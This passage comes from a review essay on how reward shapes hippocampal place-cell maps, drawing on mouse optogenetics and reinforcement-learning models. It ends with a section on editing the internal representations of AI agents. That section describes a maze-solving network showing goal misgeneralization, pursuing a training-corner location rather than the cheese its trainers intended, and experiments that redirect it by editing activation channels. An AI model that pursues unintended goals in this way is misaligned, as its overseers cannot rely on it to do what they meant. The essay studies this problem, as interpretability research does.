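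The researchers used a genetic method to tag neurons that are active during a chosen period. These neurons begin to make a light-sensitive protein, so light can reactivate them days later. The researchers tagged cells in each mouse in one context. On 30 percent of later trials, they reactivated the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that sends signals to CA3.

When the light came on in the second half of the stem, mice in the other context tended to follow the tagged context's rule. They turned left or right as that rule required, so the light had not simply triggered a movement. Their choices were indistinguishable from those they made without light in the tagged context. In another group, the researchers tagged cells while the mice sat in the dark and received water at random. Reactivating those cells reduced performance to chance in both contexts.

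This is the clearest case of a changed belief with an unchanged goal. The mice kept working for water but were wrong about which context they were in, and therefore which rule applied, rather than about their position on the track. However, light in the first half of the stem, where the cues were present, only made the mice less accurate. Julian and colleagues found that activity in the prefrontal cortex shifted toward the tagged context's pattern within hundreds of milliseconds, but their recordings there do not show whether any place fields moved.

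### A place that became attractive during sleep

De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells*, made a place attractive to a mouse while it was asleep somewhere else. Place cells keep firing during sleep, often in patterns left over from earlier exploration, so the researchers were able to reward a cell's activity when the mouse was nowhere near that cell's place field.

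Each mouse had electrodes in CA1 and one in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibers that mice will work to have stimulated. The experimenters let the mouse explore an open arena and chose one cell with a clear place field. Then, during an hour of sleep in the home cage, a computer stimulated the bundle whenever it detected a spike from that cell, nearly 600 times per mouse on average.

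Before the sleep session, the five mice had spent about as much time in the cell's field as its size would predict. After waking, they spent four to five times as long there. They also reached the field sooner, although they started each trial from a different point outside it. Two other mice went through the same procedure, but the stimulation was not rewarding for them, and they developed no preference for the field.

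Three facts suggest that the procedure added value to a location without changing the location's representation. The mice were asleep in their cages during the pairing, so they could not have experienced anything in the arena. On waking, they found the field from several starting points, which would be difficult if they were confused about where they were. De Lavilléon and colleagues also compared the fields of 11 place cells, including some that had not triggered the stimulation, before and after the sleep session. The before and after maps matched much better than maps of two different arenas did.

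Eleven cells are too few to rule out small shifts or changes elsewhere in the map. Mamad's team drew place fields toward a location by activating dopamine neurons, but their rats were awake and moving through that location at the time, which may have allowed the fields to shift.

The mice had a new goal in that they sought a new place, but they had not necessarily acquired a new desire, since stimulation of the bundle was already rewarding to them. They behaved as if they had come to believe that something good happened in that part of the arena. Their preference appeared to weaken over the third and fourth trials, when they had visited the place and received nothing, whereas a mouse that wanted the place for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest.

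The effect was large and went in the same direction in all five mice, but the sample was small. The reported P value of 0.043 comes from an approximation, and an exact version of the same test cannot give a two-sided value below 0.0625 with five animals. A separate comparison with simulated random exploration is more reassuring, because four of the five mice spent more time in the field than 95 percent of the simulated cases, and the fifth was at the 93rd percentile.

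Robinson and colleagues object that the stimulation would have rewarded any brain activity that accompanied the cell's spikes. More than a third of the stimulations came during ripples, when many place cells fire together, so the reward may have become linked to a pattern of activity across several brain regions. This weakens the claim that the chosen cell itself guided the mouse, but it is less of a problem for the idea that the stimulation added value to a location, because the wider pattern presumably represented the same place.

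### Reversing the effect of a memory

In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) tried to reverse the emotional effect of memories. They tagged cells in male mice during either a bad experience (four foot shocks in a scented box) or a good one (two hours with a female). The tagged cells were in either the dentate gyrus or the basolateral amygdala, a region outside the hippocampus involved in learning about both threats and rewards.

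Two days later, each mouse explored a different box, where light reactivated its tagged cells whenever the mouse entered one end. Mice with cells tagged during the shocks avoided that end, and mice with cells tagged during the good experience spent more time there. Both effects occurred whether the tagged cells were in the dentate gyrus or the amygdala.

The researchers then reactivated the cells during the opposite experience. Mice whose cells had been tagged during shocks received light while they spent 12 minutes with two females, and mice whose cells had been tagged during time with a female received light during shocks. Afterward, light on the dentate gyrus cells attracted the mice it had repelled and repelled those it had attracted. The effect of light on the amygdala cells did not reverse. The reversal in the dentate gyrus required the new experience, because reactivating the cells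 without it did not reverse the light's effect.

The change also affected natural recall. Mice whose dentate gyrus cells had switched from a bad association to a good one froze less than before when they returned to the box where they had been shocked, although they had not been there since. They also sniffed more, as male mice do around the scent of females. Mice with tagged amygdala cells froze more than they had during the original shocks.

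In another group, Redondo and colleagues examined the connection between the dentate gyrus and the amygdala. After the reversal procedure, stimulating the tagged dentate gyrus cells activated fewer of the amygdala cells tagged during the first experience, but about as many amygdala cells overall. The dentate gyrus cells seem to have weakened their link to one set of amygdala cells and gained influence over another, which would allow the same hippocampal cells to evoke fear at first and attraction later.

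Other work supports this division of labor. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes recordings by Biane and colleagues from ventral CA1, at the opposite end of the hippocampus from dorsal CA1. Two attractive stimuli, sugar and the urine of female mice, activated different groups of cells. The response to each stayed stable when the experimenters reversed its value.

By contrast, *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* (Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues, 2022) reported that different hippocampal cells hold good and bad memories. This suggests that hippocampal activity depends on value, but good and bad experiences usually differ in many other ways too, any of which could recruit different cells.

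Disruption could also explain part of Redondo's reversal, if any artificial activity during a new experience interferes with an old memory. Experiments in *Reactivating hippocampal-mediated memories during reconsolidation to disrupt fear* suggest that the content of the reactivated memory matters. While mice recalled a fearful experience, reactivating cells tagged during a positive experience reduced their fear more than reactivating cells tagged during another negative one. Reactivating cells tagged in the undisturbed home cage was not enough.

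Redondo and colleagues clearly changed what the mice approached and avoided, but they may also have changed the mice's beliefs. A mouse that sniffs more in the shock box may now expect to find a female there, which would be a belief about what the box contains. A mouse that no longer recognized the box would also freeze less, and might sniff more as it explored. The tests with light do not depend on recognizing the box, so they are better evidence that the effect of the reactivated memory itself had changed.

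Redondo and colleagues did not record place fields. Recordings in the shock box before and after the reversal would have shown whether the map of the box had changed. The tagging method also selects cells by how active they were during an event, not where they fired. Some of the tagged cells may have had place fields, while others may have responded to the box as a whole.

Light also makes the tagged cells fire together in a way they naturally wouldn't. This may matter less than it seems, because *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* reports that such stimulation produces patterns that also occur in the network without it.

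### A second map of a cocaine-paired place

In 2016, researchers at the University of Oxford changed the map without changing the reward. They tagged CA1 cells in mice exploring a round enclosure, this time with a protein that silences cells in response to light. Over the next six days, they recorded from five of these mice in the same enclosure, turning the light on for 30 seconds at a time.

The light silenced 133 of the 1,083 recorded cells. Another 332 cells, which had been relatively quiet in that enclosure, became more active and developed place fields. This second map initially appeared only when the light was on. Over the following days, the newly active cells also became more active with the light off, while the tagged cells became less active. At first, the mice moved around more when the light was on, as they might in an unfamiliar enclosure.

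The team then applied this to a place that mice associated with cocaine. Mice received cocaine in one of two connected compartments and a salt solution in the other, until they preferred the cocaine compartment even without the drug. The researchers tagged the cells active in that compartment during one more cocaine session. On the next three days, they returned the mice there without cocaine and silenced the tagged cells for most of each 20-minute visit.

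In a final test, the 13 tagged mice no longer preferred the cocaine compartment. Sixteen control mice, half of which had also received the light, still did. Another injection of cocaine did not restore the preference in the tagged mice, although an injection often revives a preference that has faded through ordinary unrewarded visits. The tagged mice preferred a compartment they had never seen to a familiar one, so they had not stopped choosing between places altogether.

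Here, changing the map did change what the mice pursued. One explanation is that, with different cells active, the mice mistook the compartment for a place where they had never had cocaine. If so, a false belief about where they were removed the preference, and they may have wanted cocaine as much as ever. The Oxford team thinks the mice found the compartment familiar again, which is compatible with this explanation because after three days they could have become familiar with it as a new place.

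Alternatively, the mice may have recognized the compartment and lost only its association with the drug. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could teach the mice something about the compartment unrelated to cocaine, such as where its exit is, then replace the map and test whether they still knew it. The experimenter could also give them cocaine in a third compartment to test whether they could still learn to seek a place for the drug.

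The experiment also lacked a group with a similar number of cells tagged elsewhere, which would have shown whether the effect required silencing the map of the cocaine compartment. In all the tagged mice, the cells were tagged in that compartment while the mouse was on cocaine, so some of them may have responded to the drug rather than to the place.

### How value could be outside the map and still depend on it

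| Experiment | Where the animal takes itself to be | What it seeks | Other place fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | Probably changed | Still water | Moved |
| Julian and colleagues | Context changed | Still water | Not reported |
| De Lavilléon and colleagues | Apparently unchanged | A new place | Stable in a small sample |
| Redondo and colleagues | Unknown | Reversed attraction and avoidance | Not recorded |
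| Oxford cocaine experiment | Possibly changed | No longer the cocaine place | A second map emerged |

The sleep and reversal experiments suggest that value is attached outside the map, since a place or a group of hippocampal cells gained a new effect on behavior while apparently still representing the same thing. Yet the cocaine experiment shows that replacing the map can stop an animal from pursuing something. Both results make sense if value depends on connections from particular hippocampal cells to other regions, such as the accumbens in the earlier example. Redondo's procedure seems to have changed such connections, while the new map in the cocaine experiment may have bypassed them.

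This would also explain why Robinson's and Julian's mice kept working for water. In both experiments, the light activated cells that the mice already used, and those cells' connections to later stages were intact. Edits that switch an animal from one familiar pattern to another may therefore be safer than edits that create a new pattern. No experiment has compared the two kinds directly, and the explanation assumes that the mice in the cocaine experiment lost the association for this reason.

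It also assumes that each intervention changed only what the experimenters intended, but there is little evidence for this. Robinson and colleagues checked thousands of place cells and found changes well beyond their targets. The Oxford team found no comparable shift in the firing rate or spatial coherence of the cells that did not respond to light. Spatial coherence measures how smoothly a cell's firing varies from one spot to the next, so a place field could move to another part of the enclosure without changing it. Most of those recordings also came from mice that had never received cocaine, so there is no record of what happened to the rest of the map in most of the mice that lost their preference.

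## Models of a map that learns from reward

The cocaine experiment could not show whether the mice lost their map of the compartment or only the value attached to it. A mathematical model can distinguish the two, because the modeler knows every quantity that reward has changed. Models of the hippocampus differ in what reward changes. In some, it changes only the connections that leave the map. In others, it shapes the map through the routes the animal takes, or it moves the place fields directly. The same edit to the map can therefore have different consequences in different models.

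### Value stored outside the map

The simplest model makes the division of labor in O'Keefe and Nadel's theory exact. Each place cell *i* has an activity φᵢ(s) that depends only on the animal's place *s*. A later stage, perhaps in the nucleus accumbens, multiplies each activity by a weight wᵢ, the strength of the connection from that cell, and adds up the results:

V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_Nφ_N(s)

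V(s) is the estimated value of the place. Reward changes the weights and leaves the activities alone.

When the animal moves from *s* to *s′*, the model compares its old estimate for *s* with what the animal has now found. The gap is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *r* is the reward at *s*, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each weight changes by ηδφᵢ(s), where η is a learning rate, so the rule adjusts only the weights of cells that were active at *s*.

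Suppose a track has three places, with one cell for each and food worth 1 in the third. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose the rule corrects every error in full. On the first run the food is completely unexpected, so the error is 1 and the third cell's weight becomes 1. On the second run the animal steps from the second place into the third, which is now worth 1, so the error is 0.5 and the second cell's weight becomes 0.5. After the third run the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Value has spread back from the food by one place per run, and no place field has changed.

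If the food then disappears, the error in the third place is −1, and the loss spreads back in the same way. *A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* (2021) describes this in simulated agents. An actor-critic agent has a critic that estimates value and an actor that chooses moves, and both learn from the TD error. After the reward moved, the error was negative at the old location, which helped the agents adapt.

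Gao (2022), in *A Computational Theory of Learning Flexible Reward-Seeking Behavior with Place Cells*, applied a neutral map to a virtual rat in a simulated maze of 9 by 11 meters. The rat first explored at random. The model formed 120 place fields from the positions the rat visited and strengthened the connections between cells whose fields were close together. Activity then spread along these connections, imitating the sequences that place cells replay when an animal rests. During this replay, a rule like the one above adjusted the weights onto neurons in the striatum. When Gao moved the goal, the model replayed again and relearned only the weights onto the striatum. A rat controlled by a deep Q-network, a standard method for learning from reward, needed more than 10,000 trials to adjust. The comparison somewhat favors Gao's model, because Gao supplies the new goal location so the rat doesn't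 have to find it.

*A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (Dukenbaev, Gerstenslager and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division for robots. The distances and directions of walls drive the model's place cells, and the rule that forms their place fields does not use reward. When the robot reaches a goal, the model replays the robot's path in reverse and strengthens the connection from each place cell to a reward cell, with smaller increases for cells farther back along the path.

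A neutral map fits the sleep and reversal experiments, and it makes the earlier explanation of the cocaine experiment precise. V(s) depends on the cells' activities as well as their weights. If new cells come to represent a place, their weights start at zero, so the value of the place does too.

Even a map that receives no reward signal can end up crowded around a reward. In Gao's model, place fields settle where they best cover the positions the rat has visited. Random exploration spread the fields out, but if the rat had spent most of its time near food, most of its fields would have been there. The map would then depend on reward in learning, but only through the rat's behavior.

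### A map of where the animal expects to go

In Gao's model, each weight comes to measure how soon and how often a replay starting from that cell reaches the goal cell. A successor representation stores a number like this for every pair of places, whether or not either holds a reward. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993 as a method for machine learning, and in 2017 neuroscientists proposed that place cells encode it.

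Each entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to *s′* that an animal starting from *s* can expect, where a visit *n* steps ahead counts for γⁿ. If *P* contains the probabilities of stepping from each place to each other place, then

M = I + γP + γ²P² + …

where *I* counts the visit that the animal is making now. A separate list *w* records the reward in each place, and value combines the two:

V = Mw

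The *w* in this formula contains the rewards themselves, whereas the weights in the neutral-map model contained values the animal built up over many runs. If a reward changes, the animal can update one entry of *w* and recalculate the value of every place at once.

An animal can learn *M* without any reward. It needs a separate TD error for each place, in which arriving at that place replaces reward. If the cell for *s′* fires at *s* in proportion to M(s, s′), it starts firing before the animal reaches *s′*, because a visit is expected. On a one-way track, its field therefore stretches backward along the route.

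Reward does not appear in *M*, but *P* depends on what the animal does, and an animal that has found food heads for it. Suppose place B has exits to A and C, the episode ends in either one, and γ = 0.5. At first C holds a reward of 1. An animal that has learned to seek C always goes there, so from B it expects 0 visits to A and 0.5 to C. An animal that picks exits at random expects 0.25 visits to each. Now someone moves the reward to A and updates *w* correctly.

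| Map learned while | Expected visits to A | Expected visits to C | Value of B, reward in C | Value of B, reward in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choosing at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best attainable | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The goal-trained map gives B a value of 0, although the animal could get 0.5 by turning toward A. The map still reflects the old goal because it predicts that the animal will not go to A.

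An animal already at B might not be misled, because if it compares the values of the two exits, 1 for A and 0 for C, it turns the right way. The goal-trained map can mislead it one step earlier, at a junction where it can enter either B or a side room with a reward of 0.2. That map gives B a lower value than the side room, so the animal may never enter B and discover its mistake. The random map gives B a value of 0.25, so an animal using it would choose correctly here, but it would choose wrongly if the side room held 0.3.

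*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) discusses an experiment with the same structure in people. Participants learned a series of choices leading to one of three end states, then found a large new reward at an end state they had been avoiding. They had never traveled from the start to the new reward, but they often changed their first choice correctly. People therefore can't be relying only on a successor representation left over from training.

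### A map built on a default policy

Piray and Daw's solution is to build the map on a default policy instead of on the animal's current route. The default policy is a fixed assumption about how the animal moves, such as choosing evenly among the available exits. The animal may depart from it, but at a cost that grows with the size of the departure. Adding this cost turns a hard planning problem into a linear one:

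exp(v) = MP exp(r)

In this formula, *r* lists the rewards at the possible end points, *P* contains the default probabilities of reaching each end point from the other places, and *M* measures how close those other places are to one another under the default policy. Neither *M* nor *P* depends on which end point holds the reward, so the animal can keep both when its goal changes.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose that moving carries no penalty and that the default is to choose A or C with equal probability. With a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, exp(*v*) at B is half of *e* plus half of 1, or about 1.86, so *v* is about 0.62. Swapping the rewards leaves this value unchanged. The model has no discount, so *v* is below the best attainable reward of 1 because of the penalty for departing from the default. The animal chooses the rewarded exit about 73 percent of the time. If the reward were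 10, *v* would be about 9.3 and the animal would almost always choose the rewarded exit.

This keeps the old goal out of the map only if the default policy does not favor that goal. Piray and Daw use an even default in most of their simulations, but they also use the default to explain habits and other biases. Suppose that after long training, the animal's default is to go to C 90 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 in A, it would still go to C on about 77 percent of trials. A reward of 10 would overcome the bias almost completely. The old goal would then persist as a habit that a large enough reward can override, which is a milder fault than a map that gives B no value.

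The model also covers something close to a belief edit. When a barrier blocks a passage, the new map equals the old one plus a correction that is easy to compute if the barrier affects only a few places. A successor representation can be corrected in a similar way, but it would still be based on the routes that suited the old layout. An editor who correctly changed its record of where a door leads could therefore still get bad plans from it.

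Piray and Daw assign their map to grid cells, which are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced points. They cite an experiment in which grid cells' firing patterns changed when walls turned an open box into a hairpin maze, but not when rats were trained to run the same hairpin path without the walls. This is good evidence that one map in the brain depends on the layout of the world more than on the animal's habits. But grid cells are upstream of the hippocampus, and place cells could still encode a successor representation.

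### Place fields that move

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Reward Maximization*, let the TD error change the place fields directly. On a track, each field is a bell-shaped bump:

φᵢ(x) = αᵢ² exp(−(x − λᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

The bump has its center at λᵢ and a width of σᵢ, and αᵢ sets its strength. The place cells feed an actor and a critic. After each step, the TD error adjusts the weights to both and also changes every field:

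- Center: Δλᵢ = η′δbᵢφᵢ(x)(x − λᵢ)/σᵢ²
- Width: Δσᵢ = η′δbᵢφᵢ(x)(x − λᵢ)²/σᵢ³
- Strength: Δαᵢ = η′δbᵢφᵢ(x)(2/αᵢ)

In these rules, *x* is the agent's position, η′ is the learning rate for fields, and bᵢ is the cell's weight to the critic plus a term for its influence on the agent's latest move. Kumar and colleagues count the reward on arrival at a place, one step earlier than in the formula for δ above, but this doesn't affect the argument.

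When an outcome is better than expected, δ is positive. If a cell with a positive bᵢ is active at that moment, its center moves toward the agent's position, its field widens and it fires more strongly. When an outcome is worse than expected, all three changes go in the opposite direction. A cell whose bᵢ is zero does not change. Reward therefore changes the map through the same connections that store value, and the map and the values affect each other throughout learning.

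In Kumar and colleagues' model, the place fields learn 100 times more slowly than the weights. They chose this ratio partly because animals' behavior settles before their place fields do. In Dupret's cheeseboard experiment, for example, the fields were still moving long after the rats had learned the well locations. Because the modelers built this order into the model, its match with the data is not evidence for the model.

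Kumar and colleagues trained an agent to run from −0.75 to a target at 0.5 on a track stretching from −1 to 1. Fields near the target quickly grew stronger and moved closer to it while the agent was still spending most of its time near the start, so in this model crowding doesn't come from time spent at the reward. Fields elsewhere tended to move toward the start, where a second, smaller peak appeared later. An earlier model, in *Representation learning with reward prediction errors* (2021), also moved units near a reward toward it but left distant ones mostly in place.

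Kumar and colleagues derived an approximation that helps explain the stronger firing. When the fields change slowly, the increase in a cell's αᵢ is roughly proportional to the square of its weight to the critic. αᵢ therefore grows most in the cells that contribute most to the value estimate, so firing comes to reflect value. Duvelle's results challenge this prediction, because place cells did not fire more in the richer zone. But each reward level lasted only 16 minutes, and fields that change slowly might not have had time to respond.

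Both models have trouble with the cheeseboard's marked wells. The rats behaved much the same whether or not tubes marked the wells, but crowding appeared only without the tubes. A successor representation depends on where the animal goes, so it should have been nearly the same in both conditions. Kumar's model also predicts crowding in both, since the agent estimates value only from its place cells. A richer version might let the rat attach value to the sight of the tubes, which would leave less error to move the place fields. Neither model as it stands explains why crowding depended on the need to remember.

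### Stretched and drifting fields

The rules that produce crowding also stretch the fields. Once the agent has learned that the target is valuable, steps toward it bring positive errors too. Cells with fields near the target are already weakly active during these steps, so their fields widen and extend back toward the start. Mehta and colleagues recorded this kind of stretching in rats in 1997, and researchers usually take it as support for the successor representation. Kumar and colleagues show that fields also stretch this way in an agent trained only to maximize reward.

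The two explanations predict different patterns early in learning. When Kumar and colleagues trained an agent with a successor representation on the same track, from the beginning its density of firing followed the time it spent in each place. In the reward-maximizing agent, density and time spent were negatively correlated for a while and matched only later. The two agents' maps were similar by the end, so recordings that begin after weeks of training cannot easily distinguish the models, but recordings from the first lap onward could.

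With only the rules above, the fields became extremely stable once the agent had learned the task. They drifted only after Kumar and colleagues added small random changes to each field's center, width and strength at every step. With moderate noise, individual fields changed a great deal over the following 175,000 trials, but the agent collected about as much reward as before. The model shows that behavior can stay stable while fields drift, but it doesn't explain why real fields drift.

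Moderate noise helped agents keep learning when the target moved. Kumar and colleagues gave each agent five targets in turn, changing the target every 50,000 trials. Agents without noise learned the first two targets as well as agents with noise did, but struggled with the last three. Too much noise made performance worse. A map shaped by old rewards can therefore hinder an agent when the goal changes, even if learning continues.

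The benefit of moving fields toward a reward is less clear. When Kumar and colleagues let only some field properties change, learning the widths improved performance most, followed by learning the strengths. Learning the centers brought no significant improvement, and learning them together with the strengths made performance worse. In *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps*, letting reward change the model's place cells similarly had a weak effect and did not substantially improve behavior, possibly because of the simulation's settings. Crowding of field centers, the effect experimenters most often measure, may therefore be mainly a by-product of learning.

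The benefits also shrank as the number of fields grew, and were small in large populations. Agents with eight adjustable fields learned about as fast as agents with 128 fixed ones. An animal has far more place cells than that, but Kumar and colleagues answer that only about 80 to 150 of the thousands of fields in some recordings reorganize around a reward, so the hippocampus might be adjusting just a small group.

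A more basic limitation is the term bᵢ, because a place cell would need information about the strength of its own connections to the critic and the actor. Kumar and colleagues offer no biological mechanism for this. They present the model as an account of what the changes might be for, and say that it needs more realistic learning rules before anyone can treat it as a mechanism.

### Crowding first, then a backward shift

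Yaghoubi and colleagues used a simplified version of this model to explain why some of their mice's reward cells came to fire earlier over the weeks. It treats the run from the touchscreen to the milkshake port as a line of states, from 1 at the screen to 8 at the port. The fields of its thousand place cells start out evenly spread along this line. The agent always takes the same path, and only the field centers and the weights to the critic can change.

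At first the only error occurs on the step into the port. Fields with positive weights move toward that step, so they crowd near the reward. Once the agent predicts the reward from state 7, the error there shrinks. Because state 7 has gained value, stepping from state 6 to state 7 now produces a positive error, and the fields begin to move toward state 6. The error keeps moving back toward the screen, and the fields move with it. In the simulation, the share of cells at the reward rose quickly over the early trials and then gradually declined.

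In the model, firing fields that start nearest the reward shift steadily backward, those that start on the approach shift forward and then back, and those that start near the screen shift forward late in learning. The recordings also contained both forward and backward shifts among screen and approach cells.

The backward shift appeared only when the discount factor, γ, was above about 0.1, because value is multiplied by γ at each step back from the reward. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.1, the error on the step from 6 to 7 is at most 0.1, and one step earlier it is at most 0.01. These errors are too small to pull the fields away from the reward, so the crowding remains. The threshold is far below the 0.95 used in the main simulations, so the agent needs only a little foresight for the shift to appear.

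The model fits the recordings only partly. Its cells near the reward shift backward reliably, whereas most of the mice's reward cells did not shift detectably. This version of the model also keeps the strength of every field constant, so it cannot reproduce the weaker firing of many cells. It does match the recorded decline in field density at the reward better than a successor representation, which also shifts fields backward but tends to maintain or increase that density.

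A rival explanation attributes crowding to the inputs the hippocampus receives, without needing the TD error to move place fields. On a track, the model in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki, 2026) receives signals from 600 grid cells and 600 reward-related cells. The reward-related cells are modeled on lateral entorhinal recordings by Issa's team, with half active just before the reward and half just after it. The next layer learns to reconstruct all these inputs while keeping few of its own cells active, and it develops place fields that crowd around the reward. A further layer then turns these place fields into a predictive map like the successor representation.

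This model explains crowding partly by assuming a reward signal upstream, but it does not explain how the entorhinal cells came to fire around the reward. Repeating Issa's silencing of the lateral entorhinal cortex while recording CA1 would test it against Kumar's model. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki's model predicts that crowding would weaken, while Kumar's predicts that it would persist as long as the animal still receives its dopamine signals and enough spatial input.

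### When cells remap but the read-out survives

All these models track what happens to place fields, but later stages of the brain respond to the combined activity of many cells. Martín-Sánchez, Machens and Podlaski (2025), in *Three types of remapping with linear decoders*, ask how much cells can change without altering what a later stage extracts. They assume a linear read-out, in which the later stage forms weighted sums of the cells' firing rates:

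z = Dr

Here *r* lists the firing rates, *D* contains the read-out weights, and *z* lists a few variables, such as position. The brain has many more cells than variables, so many patterns of firing give the same *z*. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues therefore write the firing rates as

r = Ez + ν

where *E* turns the variables back into firing rates and ν is any activity that the read-out cancels, so that Dν = 0. For example, if a later stage simply adds the rates of two cells, it extracts 4 from rates of 3 and 1 and also from rates of 1 and 3. Both cells have changed, but the later stage cannot detect it.

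Remapping can then happen in three ways. In encoder-decoder remapping, *E* and *D* change, so a later stage that keeps its old read-out will decode position incorrectly. In mixed-selective remapping, the cells respond to a change in some variable other than position, such as a smell or the animal's internal state, but the old read-out of position still works. In null-space remapping, only ν changes, and every encoded variable stays the same.

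When a reward moves and half the place fields change, an experimenter can't tell from the number of changed cells whether the animal's sense of position has changed. One way to check is to fit a read-out of position before the move and test it afterward. On Krishnan's track, a decoder fitted to rewarded laps did much worse after the mice stopped expecting water, so at least that read-out of position was not preserved. Golipour's recordings look more like mixed-selective remapping, because their signals for position and goal are separable. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues expect all three kinds of remapping to occur under different conditions.

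### An edit that moves position and spares reward

The same geometry shows when someone can change one variable without changing another. Suppose there are two cells, and the position read-out has weights (1, 0), so it depends only on the first cell. The reward read-out has weights (0.6, 0.8). An editor wants to increase the position signal by 1.

Suppose an edit raises the first cell's rate by 1 and leaves the second alone, a change of (1, 0). Position moves by 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, as intended, but reward also moves by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Lowering the second cell's rate by 0.75 as well keeps reward fixed. With the change (1, −0.75), position still moves by 1, and reward moves by 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.

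The general way to find this edit is to start with the position read-out, subtract the part that lies along the reward read-out, and rescale what is left. In the example, (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), and dividing by 0.64 gives (1, −0.75). The arithmetic is the same for the units of an artificial agent's world model. If the two read-outs are perpendicular, there is nothing to subtract, and the obvious edit already leaves the reward read-out's value unchanged.

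If the read-outs are parallel, no clean edit exists. For example, if the reward read-out were (2, 0), every change that moved position by 1 would move reward by 2, whatever happened to the second cell. With many cells and several signals to protect, a clean edit exists unless the position read-out is a weighted sum of the protected read-outs.

Nearly parallel read-outs also cause problems. If the reward read-out were (0.99, 0.14), the clean edit would have to lower the second cell's rate by about 7 to move position by 1. A neuron's firing rate can't go below zero, so this edit may be impossible in the brain. An artificial network may allow it, but the edit could push the units into a state that never occurred in training, and later layers might respond unpredictably.

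As with the signals *p* and *g* earlier, an edit is clean only for the read-out that the editor measured. If the circuit that chooses the animal's next move uses the weights (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8), the change (1, −0.75) shifts that circuit's reward signal by 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, while the editor's decoder shows no shift. If the circuit uses (0, 1), its signal falls by 0.75, whereas the obvious edit would have left it unchanged.

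*A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior* reports recordings from mice running on a belt with several textures. Place fields tended to start and end near the borders between textures, especially in cells that project to the nucleus accumbens. The accumbens therefore does not receive a representative sample of hippocampal activity. A decoder fitted to all the recorded cells could give weight to many that have no direct connection to the accumbens.

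The editor also has to protect the right quantity, which is how much the water is worth to the mouse. In the neutral-map model, an editor could try to hold value constant instead, because value is a linear read-out of the place cells, but some edits should change value. Suppose an edit is meant to make a mouse believe that it has reached the reward zone. If value stayed at its level from the start of the track, the mouse would believe it had arrived and yet expect no more reward than before. A successor representation records the water's worth separately, in *w*, so no edit to *M* can alter it. In the neutral-map model and in Kumar's, the weights combine where the reward is with how much it is worth, so the editor has no separate number to protect.

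## Editing what game-playing agents represent

The case for worrying about edits to artificial networks begins with an inference from brains:

- Reward shapes the hippocampal map.
- Training on reward shapes a network's representation of its world in a similar way.
- An edit to what the network represents as true acts on that same representation.
- So an edit meant to change a belief might also change the goal.

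The animal experiments support the claim that reward reshapes the hippocampal map, with exceptions such as Duvelle's arena, but they provide no evidence about artificial networks. Even if all the premises hold, they show only that editing a network's beliefs could change its goal, because reward's influence on a representation during learning does not mean that editing the representation later will change the goal. The goal is at risk only if the parts of the network that determine what it pursues respond differently to the edit than to a real change in the world.

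Some simulations reproduce the effect of reward on place cells. In *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (2022), a network learned to run a simulated rat maze for reward, and its artificial place fields differed clearly from those formed during exploration without reward. In *Representation learning with reward prediction errors*, the units closest to a reward also came to respond to a narrower area, though the paper notes that place cells do not do this. But researchers designed these networks to imitate the brain, so the resemblance is weak evidence about networks built for other purposes.

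### Redirecting a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made one of the early attempts to edit an agent's representation of its goal. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere in later tests, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent is still competent in a new situation but pursues something its trainers did not intend.

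In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71 percent of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice with 82 percent accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, so the choice was not random.

The network passes an image of the maze through a series of layers, each with many channels. Each channel is a grid of units laid out roughly like the maze. About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 that were active where the cheese was. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore mostly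 carry the location of the cheese, but they seem to carry something else too.

Setting just one of the 32,768 units in that layer to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step toward the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this score averaged 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

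Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing the agent's goal. The edit changed the place the agent sought, but the agent may still have been looking for cheese, like the rat that wrongly believed its food had moved.

Another of their experiments favors this interpretation. They calculated the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze. When they subtracted this difference with the cheese present, the agent often behaved as if there were no cheese. A difference calculated in one maze worked in another only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, whereas weakening a general attraction to cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the difference did not have the same effect as removing the cheese.

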